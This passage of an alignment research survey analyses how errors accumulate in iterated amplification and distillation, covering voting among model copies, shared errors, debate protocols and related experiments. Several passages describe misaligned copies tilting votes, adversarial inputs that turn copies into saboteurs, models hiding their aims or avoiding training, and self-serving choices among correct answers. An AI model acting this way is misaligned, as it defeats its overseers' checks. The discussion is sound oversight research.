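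Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure how large an error this gap can cause. They compare distributions over whole responses using squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Even if the best model available is close to the expert, training with log loss can select one whose squared distance from the expert is about T times larger, where T is the number of tokens in the response. For a response of 1,000 tokens, if the best model is at a squared distance of 0.0001, the selected model could be at about 0.1.

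They prove that every method that adds up a separate loss for each token, including online methods, can suffer this T-fold increase. The data contain enough information to avoid it, but the known method for extracting that information is impractical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm can remove the dependence on length, even for a simple class of models. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) are consistent with these results. On tasks of 50 to 450 steps, plain imitation got much worse as the tasks got longer, and DAgger got somewhat worse. The paper compares this with earlier tests in which the learner could represent its expert, and suggests that the capacity gap matters more than a shortage of data.

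On-policy training can help here, even on tasks with only one step. Suppose B_n solves 99% of problems with a method the student can't follow and 1% with a simpler one it can. Records of B_n's work will mostly show the first method, but scores for the student's own attempts can reward the second. Zhang and colleagues prove that on-policy training works if the teacher's preferences match the true quality of the answers, or are wrong only about answers the student can't produce. This condition resembles overseer efficiency, which also requires that the student can't exploit the overseer's mistakes.

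Common on-policy methods can still choose the wrong student. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) construct a case with one good student and one bad one. The bad student often reaches a situation that the good one would handle badly but almost never enters. If training starts with the bad student, the good one looks worse on the bad one's records, so training keeps the bad one. Giving less weight to situations that a candidate would rarely reach corrects this. They also show that learning from the student's own work can take many more samples if the teacher rates only the action the student chose, because the student may never try the action the teacher prefers. An overseer that scores finished memos without writing its own faces much the same problem.

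A weaker student can also be trained to match the expert's results instead of its behaviour. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a student can do as well as the expert if it can represent the value of taking each action and then letting the expert continue. The student must also be able to ask the expert about situations the student itself reaches, since records of the expert's work are not enough without further assumptions. In simulated control tasks, the method had its largest advantage when the student's network was much smaller than the expert's. But it guarantees only an equally good score, which the student may reach through actions the expert would never take. Developers who use it to overcome a capacity gap therefore lose the protection that made imitation attractive to Yudkowsky, and face the X-and-only-X problem again.

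## Theorems and models on repeated rounds: when errors stay bounded

The simplest estimate of the risk in a long chain multiplies together each round's probability of preserving alignment. If that probability is 99.9%, the chance that every round preserves alignment is 0.999^100, or about 90%, for 100 rounds and about 37% for 1,000. Smaller steps make each new model easier to oversee, but reaching the same capability then takes more rounds. Making the steps ten times smaller lowers the total risk only if the risk per round falls more than tenfold.

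This calculation treats every failure as permanent, which is too pessimistic if later rounds can correct earlier ones. Suppose each round has a 0.1% chance of spoiling a good model and a 10% chance of repairing a bad one. The model then has about a 99% chance of being good, whether the chain has 1,000 rounds or a million. H might, for example, repair a model's habit of overlooking a contract's schedules. A model that hides its aims is harder to repair, because copies of it help to judge its successor.

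In another respect, the calculation is too optimistic because it keeps the risk per round fixed. ALBA warned that rare errors could spread up the hierarchy. If H combines ten answers and one bad answer spoils the result, each round multiplies a small error rate by about ten. Even if the first model fails only once in a billion answers, each answer after nine rounds depends on a billion of that model's answers, and the chance that at least one is bad is 63%.

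### Voting among copies

In October 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy called *reliability amplification*. He calls a policy, or way of acting, *benign* if it isn't trying to do anything its operator would object to, and *ε-close to benign* if its total variation distance from some benign policy is at most ε. An ε-close policy behaves like a trustworthy assistant with probability 1 − ε and, in the worst case, like an adversary with probability ε. Reliability amplification aims to combine several copies of such a policy into one with a much smaller ε.

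In his scheme, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If ε is 1%, two or more copies are bad in only about 0.03% of decisions, so the main case to handle is a single bad copy, which occurs in about 3%. Choosing at random would pick the bad proposal in a third of those cases, leaving the overall failure rate at about 1%. Voting therefore helps only as far as the two good copies can recognise each other's proposals as good. If they always can, the failure rate drops from ε to about 3ε².

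Christiano thought it more likely that voting would only cut ε by a constant factor. For example, if a lone bad copy decides the vote one time in ten, a vote among three copies reduces ε to 0.3ε, and a vote among three such groups reduces it to 0.09ε. When H combines ten answers, this is just enough to stop the error rate from growing, since 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, but it takes nine times as much work.

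Voting also costs capability, because copies that spend time criticising each other's proposals have less time to think about their own. Let a vote cut the error rate by a factor R and lower capability by Δ, and let capability amplification raise the error rate by a factor R′ and raise capability by Δ′. The loop can improve both if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability restored. The logarithms are there because error factors multiply while capability gains add. If amplification adds 3 units of capability and makes errors ten times as common, the left side is 3 (using base-10 logarithms). If a vote reduces capability by 1 unit and cuts errors to a quarter, the right side is about 1.7. Two votes per amplification then more than restore reliability and reduce capability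 by 2 units, leaving a net gain of 1. If each vote reduced capability by 2 units, the right side would be about 3.3, and restoring reliability would use up more capability than amplification had added.

Christiano considered this condition "quite plausible" but not certain. It is easy to meet if voting takes ε to the order of ε² and ε is already tiny, because a vote then cuts an error rate of one in a million by a factor of over 300,000. But the scheme needs several other things to be true:

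- The good copies must be able to agree. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies that chose different good answers can't tell them from the bad one, no vote can bring the error rate below 1%.
- In tasks with several steps, the copies need a plan that any of them could continue. Otherwise, taking one copy's first action commits the group to a plan that only that copy understands.
- The copies must have similar abilities. A superintelligent adversary would probably get its way with two ordinary assistants. Even if it couldn't win outright, at least one copy is bad in about 3ε of votes, so it would have more chances to tilt the choice than if a single copy made every decision.

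Approval-based distillation has some built-in protection of this kind. If the overseer gives random, wrong ratings 1% of the time, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1 changes by at most 0.01. The model will still learn to avoid anything the overseer usually rates as terrible, whereas a model trained by imitation may learn to reproduce the overseer's failures. The protection disappears when the overseer always makes the same mistake about the same kind of action.

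### A chain with a tipping point

A simple calculation shows how voting and fresh errors balance. H consults A_n ten times for each answer, and one bad consultation spoils it. If A_n has an error rate of ε, one run of this process goes wrong with probability of about 10ε. H carries out three runs and puts the results to a vote, which fails if at least two runs are bad. With independent errors, the chance of that is about 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε². Training A_(n+1) then adds a new error rate, δ:

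next ε = δ + 300ε².

This approximation works while ε is small, and it assumes that good runs always recognise each other.

If δ is 0.0005, or one new error in 2,000 answers, a chain that starts with an error rate below about 0.0027 settles at about 0.0006, however many rounds follow. A chain that starts at 0.004 passes 1% by the third round and fails almost every time within six. The same training method and vote can therefore produce a stable chain or a useless one, depending on the first model's error rate.

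If δ is 0.001, the error rate has no resting point. Starting from 0.001, it reaches 0.0020 after five rounds, 0.0046 after ten and 0.088 after thirteen. The increases get smaller over the first four rounds, so a developer who stopped measuring then might conclude that the error rate was levelling off.

With a vote of three runs, the chain can tolerate a δ of up to 1/1,200, or about 0.0008. A vote of five runs raises this limit to nearly 0.004, because the vote then fails only if three or more runs are bad. It takes 50 consultations per answer instead of 30, a modest increase for tolerating more than four times as much new error.

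### Errors that every copy makes

These results depend on errors being independent. If A_n has a 0.1% chance of failing on any question, a three-way majority vote cuts the rate to about three in a million. If it always fails on the same one question in 1,000, the vote changes nothing. On a question where A_n fails 60% of the time, the same vote raises the failure rate to about 65%.

Let c be the fraction of A_n's errors that all its copies share. A shared error gets through the vote if any of the ten consultations runs into it, so

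next ε = δ + 10cε + 300(1 − c)²ε².

Once c reaches 0.1, the middle term is at least as large as ε. Each round then passes on all the old error and adds more, so the error rate keeps growing, however small δ is. Adding voters doesn't help, because the middle term doesn't depend on how many there are. With δ at 0.0005, the resting point disappears at a much lower c, once it exceeds about 0.024. If H needs 100 consultations per answer, the 0.1 threshold drops to 0.01.

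Keeping c constant is optimistic, because the shared errors that survive the vote go into the training records, where all the copies of A_(n+1) may learn them too. Let s be the rate of shared errors, and suppose that they stay shared between rounds. Without correction, any nonzero s grows tenfold each round. If H catches a fraction h of these errors, s grows by a factor of 10(1 − h), so H has to catch at least 90% of them to stop the growth. The threshold would be lower for a task where one bad consultation rarely makes the answer wrong.

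Predictor efficiency doesn't supply this correction. If H can foresee that A_n will overlook the schedules, H can compensate by asking about them separately. An error that no overseer can foresee is harder to exploit, but for the same reason no overseer can correct it. Voting still removes the error if different copies make it on different occasions, but if every copy makes it, it passes to the next model. Making errors hard to exploit therefore helps a long chain only if the errors are also independent across copies.

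Luca Rade made a similar objection. Rade grants that voting removes any error an aligned model can identify, as Christiano intended, but argues that a small hidden error will appear in thousands of copies and spread in many different forms. Hidden errors can arise because A_(n+1) learns from what H does without access to H's memories. If H refuses a contract because of a bad experience with the supplier, the model will try to predict the refusal from the contract's wording. The model may also learn how a corrigible assistant behaves without learning what corrigibility is, and so behave differently when circumstances change.

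Rade compares the result to a random walk with many tiny steps, in which voting keeps each model close to the previous one but not to the original aim. If each round moves the model one unit in a random direction, it will typically be about 10 units away after 100 rounds. But H takes part in every round and may pull the model back. If H removes a tenth of the accumulated distance each time, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3 units. Rade's argument therefore depends on errors that H can't see and so can't correct. A commenter on a different discussion suggested avoiding the accumulation by amplifying only once, with a very large team. That would leave only one round's distillation error, but it would require the heavy computation that distillation was supposed to avoid.

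Christiano treats shared failures as a separate problem from reliability. He gives the example of a copy of himself that feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. A large group of copies would rarely contain two with the urge on the same day. But a clever argument might persuade any copy to sabotage the group's work, and showing it to ten copies would produce ten saboteurs. He calls such an input an *attack* and uses *security amplification* to mean making attacks harder to find.

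He proposes dividing the input as well as the work, so that no copy reads all of a dangerous message. He measures a query's complexity as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person asked to produce queries at random would produce Q. Each step must divide a query into simpler ones, until all of them are simpler than the simplest attack. If a query has 16 parts, each part must leave out about 5 bits of information about the whole.

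The method therefore needs a person who is secure against simple queries. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random queries would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. His estimates put the simplest attack between about 27 and 100 bits. Ten people could test about 2 million queries a year at 30 seconds each. Dividing the input also loses abilities, since a translator who never sees a whole sentence translates badly. Christiano later wrote that this method couldn't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible. Even if it worked, it would remove only the weaknesses that come from the person, and those that training adds would remain.

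### Noisy circuits and repeated policy improvement

Engineers faced a similar problem with unreliable components long before AI safety existed. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, study a model that John von Neumann proposed in 1952. A circuit consists of gates, each of which computes a yes or no from its inputs and gives the wrong output with probability g, independently of the others. If the three inputs to a majority gate are each wrong with probability a, its output is wrong with probability

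(1 − g)(a³ + 3a²(1 − a)) + g((1 − a)³ + 3a(1 − a)²).

With g at 1% and a at 5%, the output is wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the vote has helped. With g at 20% and the same a, the output is wrong about 20% of the time, so the vote has made things worse. Von Neumann noticed that once g reaches 1/6, the output is less reliable than the inputs for every a below one half. He also showed that circuits that alternate layers of computation with layers of voting can compute reliably if g is below 0.73%.

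In 1991 Hajek and Weller proved that 1/6 is the exact limit on the gate error rate for tree-shaped circuits of three-input gates. Evans and Schulman found the limit for gates with any odd number of inputs, which is about 0.233 for five and 0.271 for seven. Below the limit, the chance of a wrong final answer stays under a fixed value less than one half, however large the circuit.

This is encouraging for amplification, because it shows that a tree of unreliable parts can grow indefinitely without its errors growing too. The limit is far above the 1/1,200 in the example with ten consultations, partly because a circuit can vote repeatedly between steps of computation. But the result assumes that gates fail independently, and each gate has one correct output that other gates can reproduce. Copies of a distilled model share weights and training data, so their errors may not be independent, and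 two good memos about a contract may have hardly a sentence in common.

Reinforcement learning offers a bound of a different kind, for a method called approximate policy iteration. An agent estimates how much future reward its current policy will earn from each situation, switches to the actions that look best according to those estimates, and repeats. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step later count γ times as much. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the policy's eventual loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

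2γε / (1 − γ)².

This bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so small errors can't accumulate without limit, but they can still become large. The bound is 180ε when γ is 0.9 and 19,800ε when γ is 0.99. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) notes that the bound is tight, meaning that the loss can come arbitrarily close to it. The paper also shows that cycling through the policies from earlier rounds, instead of using only the latest, can reduce the bound. With a long enough cycle, it falls to 2γε / (1 − γ), or 198ε when γ is 0.99.

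The limit is easiest to explain with value iteration, a related method that directly updates its estimates of the best possible future reward. If the largest error in those estimates is e, the next round's error is at most γe + ε, so over many rounds the bound approaches ε / (1 − γ). The error stays bounded because each round uses the real reward again, and the old error affects only the discounted estimate of later reward.

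Amplification has no outside reward, so H's judgement is the only fixed reference, and most of what H knows about a large question comes from A_n. The method does not guarantee that the old error shrinks each round. In the example with shared errors, a round multiplied the old error by 10c, which can exceed 1. The bound for policy iteration also requires ε to be the largest error in any situation, as the earlier single-round bound does.

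### Limits on error growth in debate

In 2025, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on similar questions for *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides who is right. Debate usually divides a large claim into smaller ones, as amplification does, but the person judges only one small claim at the end. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI research assistant is safe. They expect the judges' random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. Human biases can produce systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation Bias*.

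In the proposed safety case, debates continue to check the assistant's answers and actions during deployment, and developers retrain it at regular intervals, so the case doesn't assume that a low error rate after training will last. This gives the system a fresh signal in every round, much as the reward does in policy iteration. If each decision loses at most L and developers retrain after every k decisions, the total loss over T decisions is on the order of Lk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. But this result assumes a perfect training signal, and it is useful only if no small number of decisions can cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument this way, partly because a model might deliberately avoid trying strategies that training would reinforce.

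Debates can also contain an error that nobody can locate. For example, a dishonest debater claims that a 200-digit number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims is false, but neither debater can work out which. In earlier forms of debate, the honest debater has to point to a false claim and usually picks a true one.

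*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A *prover* divides the claim into parts, and an *estimator* gives each part a probability. The prover then chooses a part to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. Apart from a reward for its opening answer, the prover gains only by predicting the direction of the estimator's error, so the estimator needs to be efficient relative to the prover but not accurate. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor, and the prover can't do much better.

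The proof builds the estimator through the kind of repeated auditing used for outcome indistinguishability. The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover if the number of parts is small. The computing power needed grows with 2^(3q) for q parts, which is a factor of 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover needs a *stable* argument to limit how much errors grow between levels. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, even if the errors in different parts are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds do. Here ρ is 4. If ten consultations must all be right, ρ is 10. Over five levels, errors could grow by a factor of up to 1,024 with ρ = 4 and up to 100,000 with ρ =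 10.

Majority voting looks much weaker if the copies' errors can be correlated. If three copies each err 1% of the time, and exactly two err whenever any copy does, the majority is wrong 1.5% of the time, which is worse than trusting one copy. With independent errors, it would be wrong only 0.03% of the time.

Under the main result for training, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly once both sides are close to playing their best strategies. For this to hold, an honest prover must have a stable argument, and know the answer to every part of it, on all but ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 1%, training produces correct answers more than 95% of the time if each condition fails on no more than about one question in 410,000. The estimator can still defeat an unstable argument when it is false, but may also defeat it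 when it is true. The original 2025 proof had a mistake in its definition of stability, which was corrected in July 2026.

The theorem assumes that the human judgement at the end of the debate is correct. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, where nobody knows which ones. It proposes letting the side arguing against a claim overwrite the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that size. If both sides have unlimited computing power, a claim can then win only if its argument survives every possible set of errors of that size.

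This depends heavily on which questions the fraction refers to. H might misjudge only 0.1% of the contracts that lawyers normally see, while the debaters learn to argue almost entirely about contracts in that 0.1%. A commenter raised a related problem with questions about a single case, such as whether a particular program will ever stop running. All the answers relevant to that program may fit within the small fraction that the opponent can overwrite, so even a true claim would lose. It is also hard to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One reply suggested raising the allowance until the debates stop making progress and then lowering it slightly, which would set it by what is useful instead of by how often people are wrong.

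Even a very low error rate might not be enough. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) warn that when a task has many correct solutions, a misaligned model could choose among them to serve its own purposes. For example, a model might draft a thousand sound contracts and always choose the wording that favours one supplier, yet none of the contracts would count as an error in ε. Pfau and Irving propose a competitive training game in which the model has nothing to gain from such choices if both players play their best strategies.

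Shared errors can also affect the evidence that a model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten research papers, each providing evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If each paper independently had a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance of all ten being misleading would be about one in ten million. But if all ten relied on the same assumption, and it had a 10% chance of being false, the chance would be at least 10%. In most sciences, later results eventually expose such mistakes, but an alignment team might deploy a dangerous model because of an overly optimistic safety assessment before anyone finds the error.

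## Experiments on amplification, distillation and voting

Whether a long chain stabilizes or fails depends on how much error each distillation adds, how much of it H's checking removes, and how many errors the copies of a model share. Only experiments can measure these quantities, and most so far have tested one part of the loop at a time.

### The first test of the whole loop

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran the complete loop of amplification and distillation on five puzzles with exact answers. They trained small neural networks on strings of symbols, and a short program stood in for H. In one puzzle, the model receives a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to a different place, and must find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. In the others, it must find the value of a variable defined by a chain of assignments, the sum of a function over all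 inputs that match a pattern, the distance between two points in a graph, or the label of the tree that contains a given point.

H's program can divide a question but needs the model's help to answer it. To apply the permutation 50 times, it asks the model where the item is after 25 applications, then asks where the item in that place will be after 25 more. To apply it 25 times, it asks about 12 applications twice and looks up the last one itself. These lookups are always right, so the process always has correct single-step answers to build on.

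H′, the network that learned to stand in for this program, needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to it, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary supervised learning, which trains directly on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. Learning to split a problem can therefore take far less data than learning to solve it from examples. The main result was that amplification reached similar accuracy to supervised learning with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice as much computation per question.

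The experimenters used several methods to keep training stable while its targets changed:

- They updated H′ throughout, since the answers it had to combine changed as the model improved.
- The team used an average of the model's weights over about the last 1,000 batches of training, so one bad update could not immediately distort the next targets.
- Training began with puzzles of size 8. The size increased only when the model could predict at least 85% of its team's answers, up to a maximum of 64.
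- When the model's answers to subquestions were inconsistent or inconclusive, H returned a question mark instead of guessing.

The 85% threshold measures agreement with the team, so a model could pass it by copying the team's wrong answers. In these puzzles the lookups made that unlikely. In the network puzzle, H could also repair bad answers by comparing the model's suggested first step with an alternative, checking that both were real neighbours of the starting point, and keeping whichever seemed closer to the destination.

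Errors still accumulated. In the permutation puzzle, the model was always less accurate than its team. The team was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was one level below, because the team needed several of the model's easier answers to be right. A permutation never sends two items to the same place, so if the first step is wrong, a correct second step still gives a wrong answer.

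Five levels were few enough to keep compounding errors manageable. If distillation adds an error rate of δ at each level and each answer depends on two answers from the level below, the error rates at the five levels are about δ, 3δ, 7δ, 15δ and 31δ. With a δ of 0.1%, the model gets about 3% of the hardest questions wrong. With twenty levels, keeping the error rate at 1% would require a δ of about one in 100 million, unless H could correct some of the errors.

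The experiment shows that the loop can learn without an outside reward, but it gives little evidence about subtle misjudgement. An answer to one of these puzzles is right or wrong, and H's program has no preferences that a persuasive answer could exploit. A memo about a contract, by contrast, can get every clause right and still mislead the reader about the risk. The experimenters also chose the training questions so that every subquestion would come up reasonably often, which guaranteed the coverage that the safety argument has to assume. They did not test predictor efficiency, because they measured average accuracy on randomly generated questions and did not report whether a tester could predict which questions the model would get wrong.

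Christiano and colleagues left natural tasks, human decisions about how to split them, and learned rewards to future work. Three years later, OpenAI took up natural tasks and learned rewards in its work on summarizing novels.

### Predicting what a person would conclude

Distillation also has to work when the overseer's answer is a considered judgement. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to use people's first judgements to predict what they would conclude after several minutes. Slow judgements are hard to collect in large numbers, so they hoped to train on a few of them together with many quick ones.

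More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 judgements on two tasks. In one, they judged whether a statement such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms" was true, without looking anything up. In the other, they judged claims by American politicians and could search the web. Each person gave a probability after 15 or 30 seconds and could revise it twice, giving a final answer within about four minutes on the first task and eight on the second.

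The predictions were only a little better than a constant guess. On the estimation task, always predicting that the person would answer 50% gave a mean squared error of 0.138. The best method reduced this to 0.098, which lowered the typical error from 37 percentage points to 31. On political claims, the best method reduced the mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.123. When the experimenters hid about 97% of the slow judgements from training, the error on the estimation task rose to 0.112, still below the constant guess's 0.138, so the quick judgements carried some information.

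With all the data, the best method on both tasks ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person. It used only other judgements about the same question, so it could not help with questions that nobody had yet considered, which a distilled model has to answer all the time.

A model can have the correct answers and still predict people's judgments poorly. Always predicting that people would give the correct answer with complete confidence scored 0.216 on the estimation task and 0.242 on the political one, worse than always guessing 50%, because people were often unsure or mistaken. Training a model to imitate an overseer therefore rewards it for reproducing the overseer's doubts and errors, even when it could give a better answer.

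Evans and colleagues attributed much of the result to their data. People's slow answers were not much better than their quick ones, differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and there were fewer than 2,500 questions for each task. Language models now handle such questions far better than 2018 methods did, so the poor scores are not evidence that distillation fails today. Collecting enough slow judgements is still difficult, and this matters more when each one takes B_n an hour.

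A newer experiment found a failure that more data may not fix. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes attempts to teach language models to reproduce a search, using puzzles that include cryptarithms, sums in which each letter stands for a digit. Solving a cryptarithm by search means trying an assignment of digits to letters, following its consequences, and abandoning it if it leads to a contradiction. Models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters all failed. They learned what a written search looks like, but produced a verdict without doing the work that should support it.

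The training loss didn't reveal the models' failure on cryptarithms. Over fourteen rounds of training, it fell as low as it could go, but the models failed when they had to continue from their own text. According to the paper, they had no faithful step-by-step account of the search to imitate, because the written steps leave out work needed to choose the right branch. The permutation puzzle doesn't have this problem, because each step follows from the one before. A distilled model may therefore learn some of B_n's procedures well and only imitate the appearance of others.

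### Errors in summaries of summaries

OpenAI returned to splitting tasks in 2021 with a team that included Christiano. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The training books were mostly fiction and averaged over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages and a model summarised each passage. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. People wrote some of the training examples and compared pairs of the model's summaries. They could do this quickly because they didn't have to read the book. Reading it would have made each comparison more than 50 times as expensive.

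For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of it on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. But its average score was far below that of the human summaries, and its whole-book scores were significantly lower than its scores on any of the individual steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to errors that accumulated at each level.

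An example from *Pride and Prejudice* shows how an error gets into the tree. In one passage, a character asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model had only the passage as input, and its summary described a proposal of marriage. The next level up works from this summary instead of the scene, so even a perfect summary of it will repeat the mistake.

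The people who supervised the training could not correct it either. They judged each summary only against the text that the model had received, so a summary that accurately repeated the false proposal deserved a high score. The final summary could therefore be wrong even if every rating in the tree was right. H has the same problem in the contract example when an assistant misreads a clause and H sees only the assistant's answer. A person can trace a claim down through the summaries to the original passage, but must first suspect that it is wrong. An omission leaves no claim to trace. If a character's resentment shows only in small details spread across a novel, each detail may be too minor to include in the summary of its section, and the theme is then missing from the final summary.

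Further training on the lowest level also generally improved ratings at the next level, even though it changed the inputs that the higher level had learned to handle. But training on the whole tree gave disappointing results. The last large model trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before it, and models trained on only the first dozen or so passages and one summary of them did about as well. The paper suggests that compounding errors and changing inputs may have made the higher levels hard to train.

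This experiment tested amplification with real language and human judgement but left out the final distillation, so the model still had to work through the whole tree for every book. The experiment shows how errors spread up through one large amplified task, but not what happens when the final summaries become training data for another model.

### A million steps without an error

A long task can succeed if the system corrects errors before they spread. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and made every move correctly.

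MAKER gives each move to a fresh call of the model. The call receives the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, and returns a move and the resulting position. The system keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its errors go to a single wrong answer, the vote picks the right answer with probability

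p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The experimenters used k = 3. If p is 0.99, the vote fails about once in a million steps, so a full run has roughly a one in three chance of being perfect. If p is 0.999, the chance is about 99.9%. Without voting, a model with that accuracy would make about a thousand mistakes. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at p = 0.999, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead one vote larger.

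Voting after every small step works much better than voting on the finished result. In the earlier calculation, H consulted the model ten times in each of three runs, and a majority of runs failed with probability about 300ε². If H instead asked each of the ten questions three times and took the majority answer before moving on, the number of consultations would still be 30, but the probability of failure would be only about 30ε². The chain could then tolerate ten times as much new error in each round, about 1 in 120 instead of 1 in 1,200, provided the errors are independent.

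Errors in the puzzle were unusually easy to correct. Each step has one right answer that different calls can reproduce exactly, so votes can be counted without judgement. The prompt also supplies the strategy, and everything a call needs fits in a short description of the position. H has no such step-by-step strategy for reviewing a contract. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to make one, and they tested only execution in the main experiment.

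They also took precautions against errors that recur. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. The error rate rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten once answers passed about 700 tokens. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, since they were rare, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced only one or two such steps in the whole run, but there were many more when the system accepted long answers and tried to repair bad formatting.

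At step 10,241, a shared error came close to defeating the vote. Some calls read a stack of disks from the wrong end and mistook the largest disk on a peg for the top one. They chose the same illegal move but gave different positions for the result, which split their votes. The right answer won after 18 votes. If a model is right only 60% of the time at some step and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead will still select the wrong answer 23% of the time. If it is right less than half the time, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

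In a smaller experiment, the model also had to decide how to split the problem. Some calls to the model proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler tasks, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this for up to five levels. With enough votes, it correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of the six-digit pairs. This experiment is closer to amplification than the disk puzzle was, but multiplication still has exact answers, and no new model was trained on the results.

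Another experiment did put voting inside a training loop. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models solve slightly harder problems than those they trained on, train on their own answers, and repeat. When the answers are poor, the next model does worse and produces even worse answers for the following round.

Voting among five separately trained models greatly improved the training data. On multiplication of five-digit by six-digit numbers, the models averaged only 31% accuracy. Keeping only answers on which at least four of the five agreed raised accuracy to 93.3%. Problems without that much agreement are dropped, which makes this kind of vote safer than a system that must always choose a winner. The remaining 6.7% of the kept answers are errors on which at least four models agreed, and these go into the next round of training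 as if they were correct.

Some of the errors were also easy to predict. When models added numbers written with their digits in reverse order, wrong answers were often too short, and this became more common in later rounds. A tester who knows this can reject short answers even when every model agrees on them.

### How often models make the same mistake

According to the earlier calculation, voting cannot stabilise the chain if one bad answer out of ten spoils H's result and all the copies share at least 10% of their errors. Several studies have measured how often different language models make the same mistake, but none of them measured exactly this fraction.

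*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

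These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose two models each miss 10% of questions. If their misses are independent, each model is wrong on a tenth of the questions the other misses. With 60% agreement, it then gives the same wrong answer on 6% of the questions the other misses. If half of each model's misses fall on the same questions, the figure is 30%. So with 60% agreement, the share of errors that two models have in common could be above or below the 10% limit.

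In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a measure closer to the shared fraction. They tested 38 models five times on each question. For each pair of models, they took every pairing of answers in which at least one was wrong and calculated the percentage in which both models gave the same wrong answer. On a set of difficult science questions, four pairs chosen to illustrate the range scored between 2.1% and 46.5%. If the models in a pair are equally accurate, a score of 2.1% means they share between 2.1% and 4.1% of their errors, and a score of 46.5% means they share between 46.5% and about 63%.

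The limit falls within the range, but the comparison is rough. Multiple-choice questions leave few ways to be wrong, which raises agreement, and hard exam questions differ from the small questions H would ask. Two models may also share an error that a third does not. But copies of one model are likely to be more alike than models from different developers. A direct measurement would ask one distilled model each of H's typical questions many times and count how many of its errors recur every time. MAKER's run came close to this for a very simple kind of question.

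Voting might work better with different models as voters. Tieman and Markou estimated how differently two models write by compressing their answers together, which saves more space when the texts have similar patterns. After a correction for chance, the pairs that wrote most differently shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs. Differences in the answers' meaning had almost no effect on their own. They did not test whether choosing voters this way improves a vote. In iterated amplification, the voters would also learn from the same overseer, so even models with very different designs could inherit B_n's consistent mistakes.

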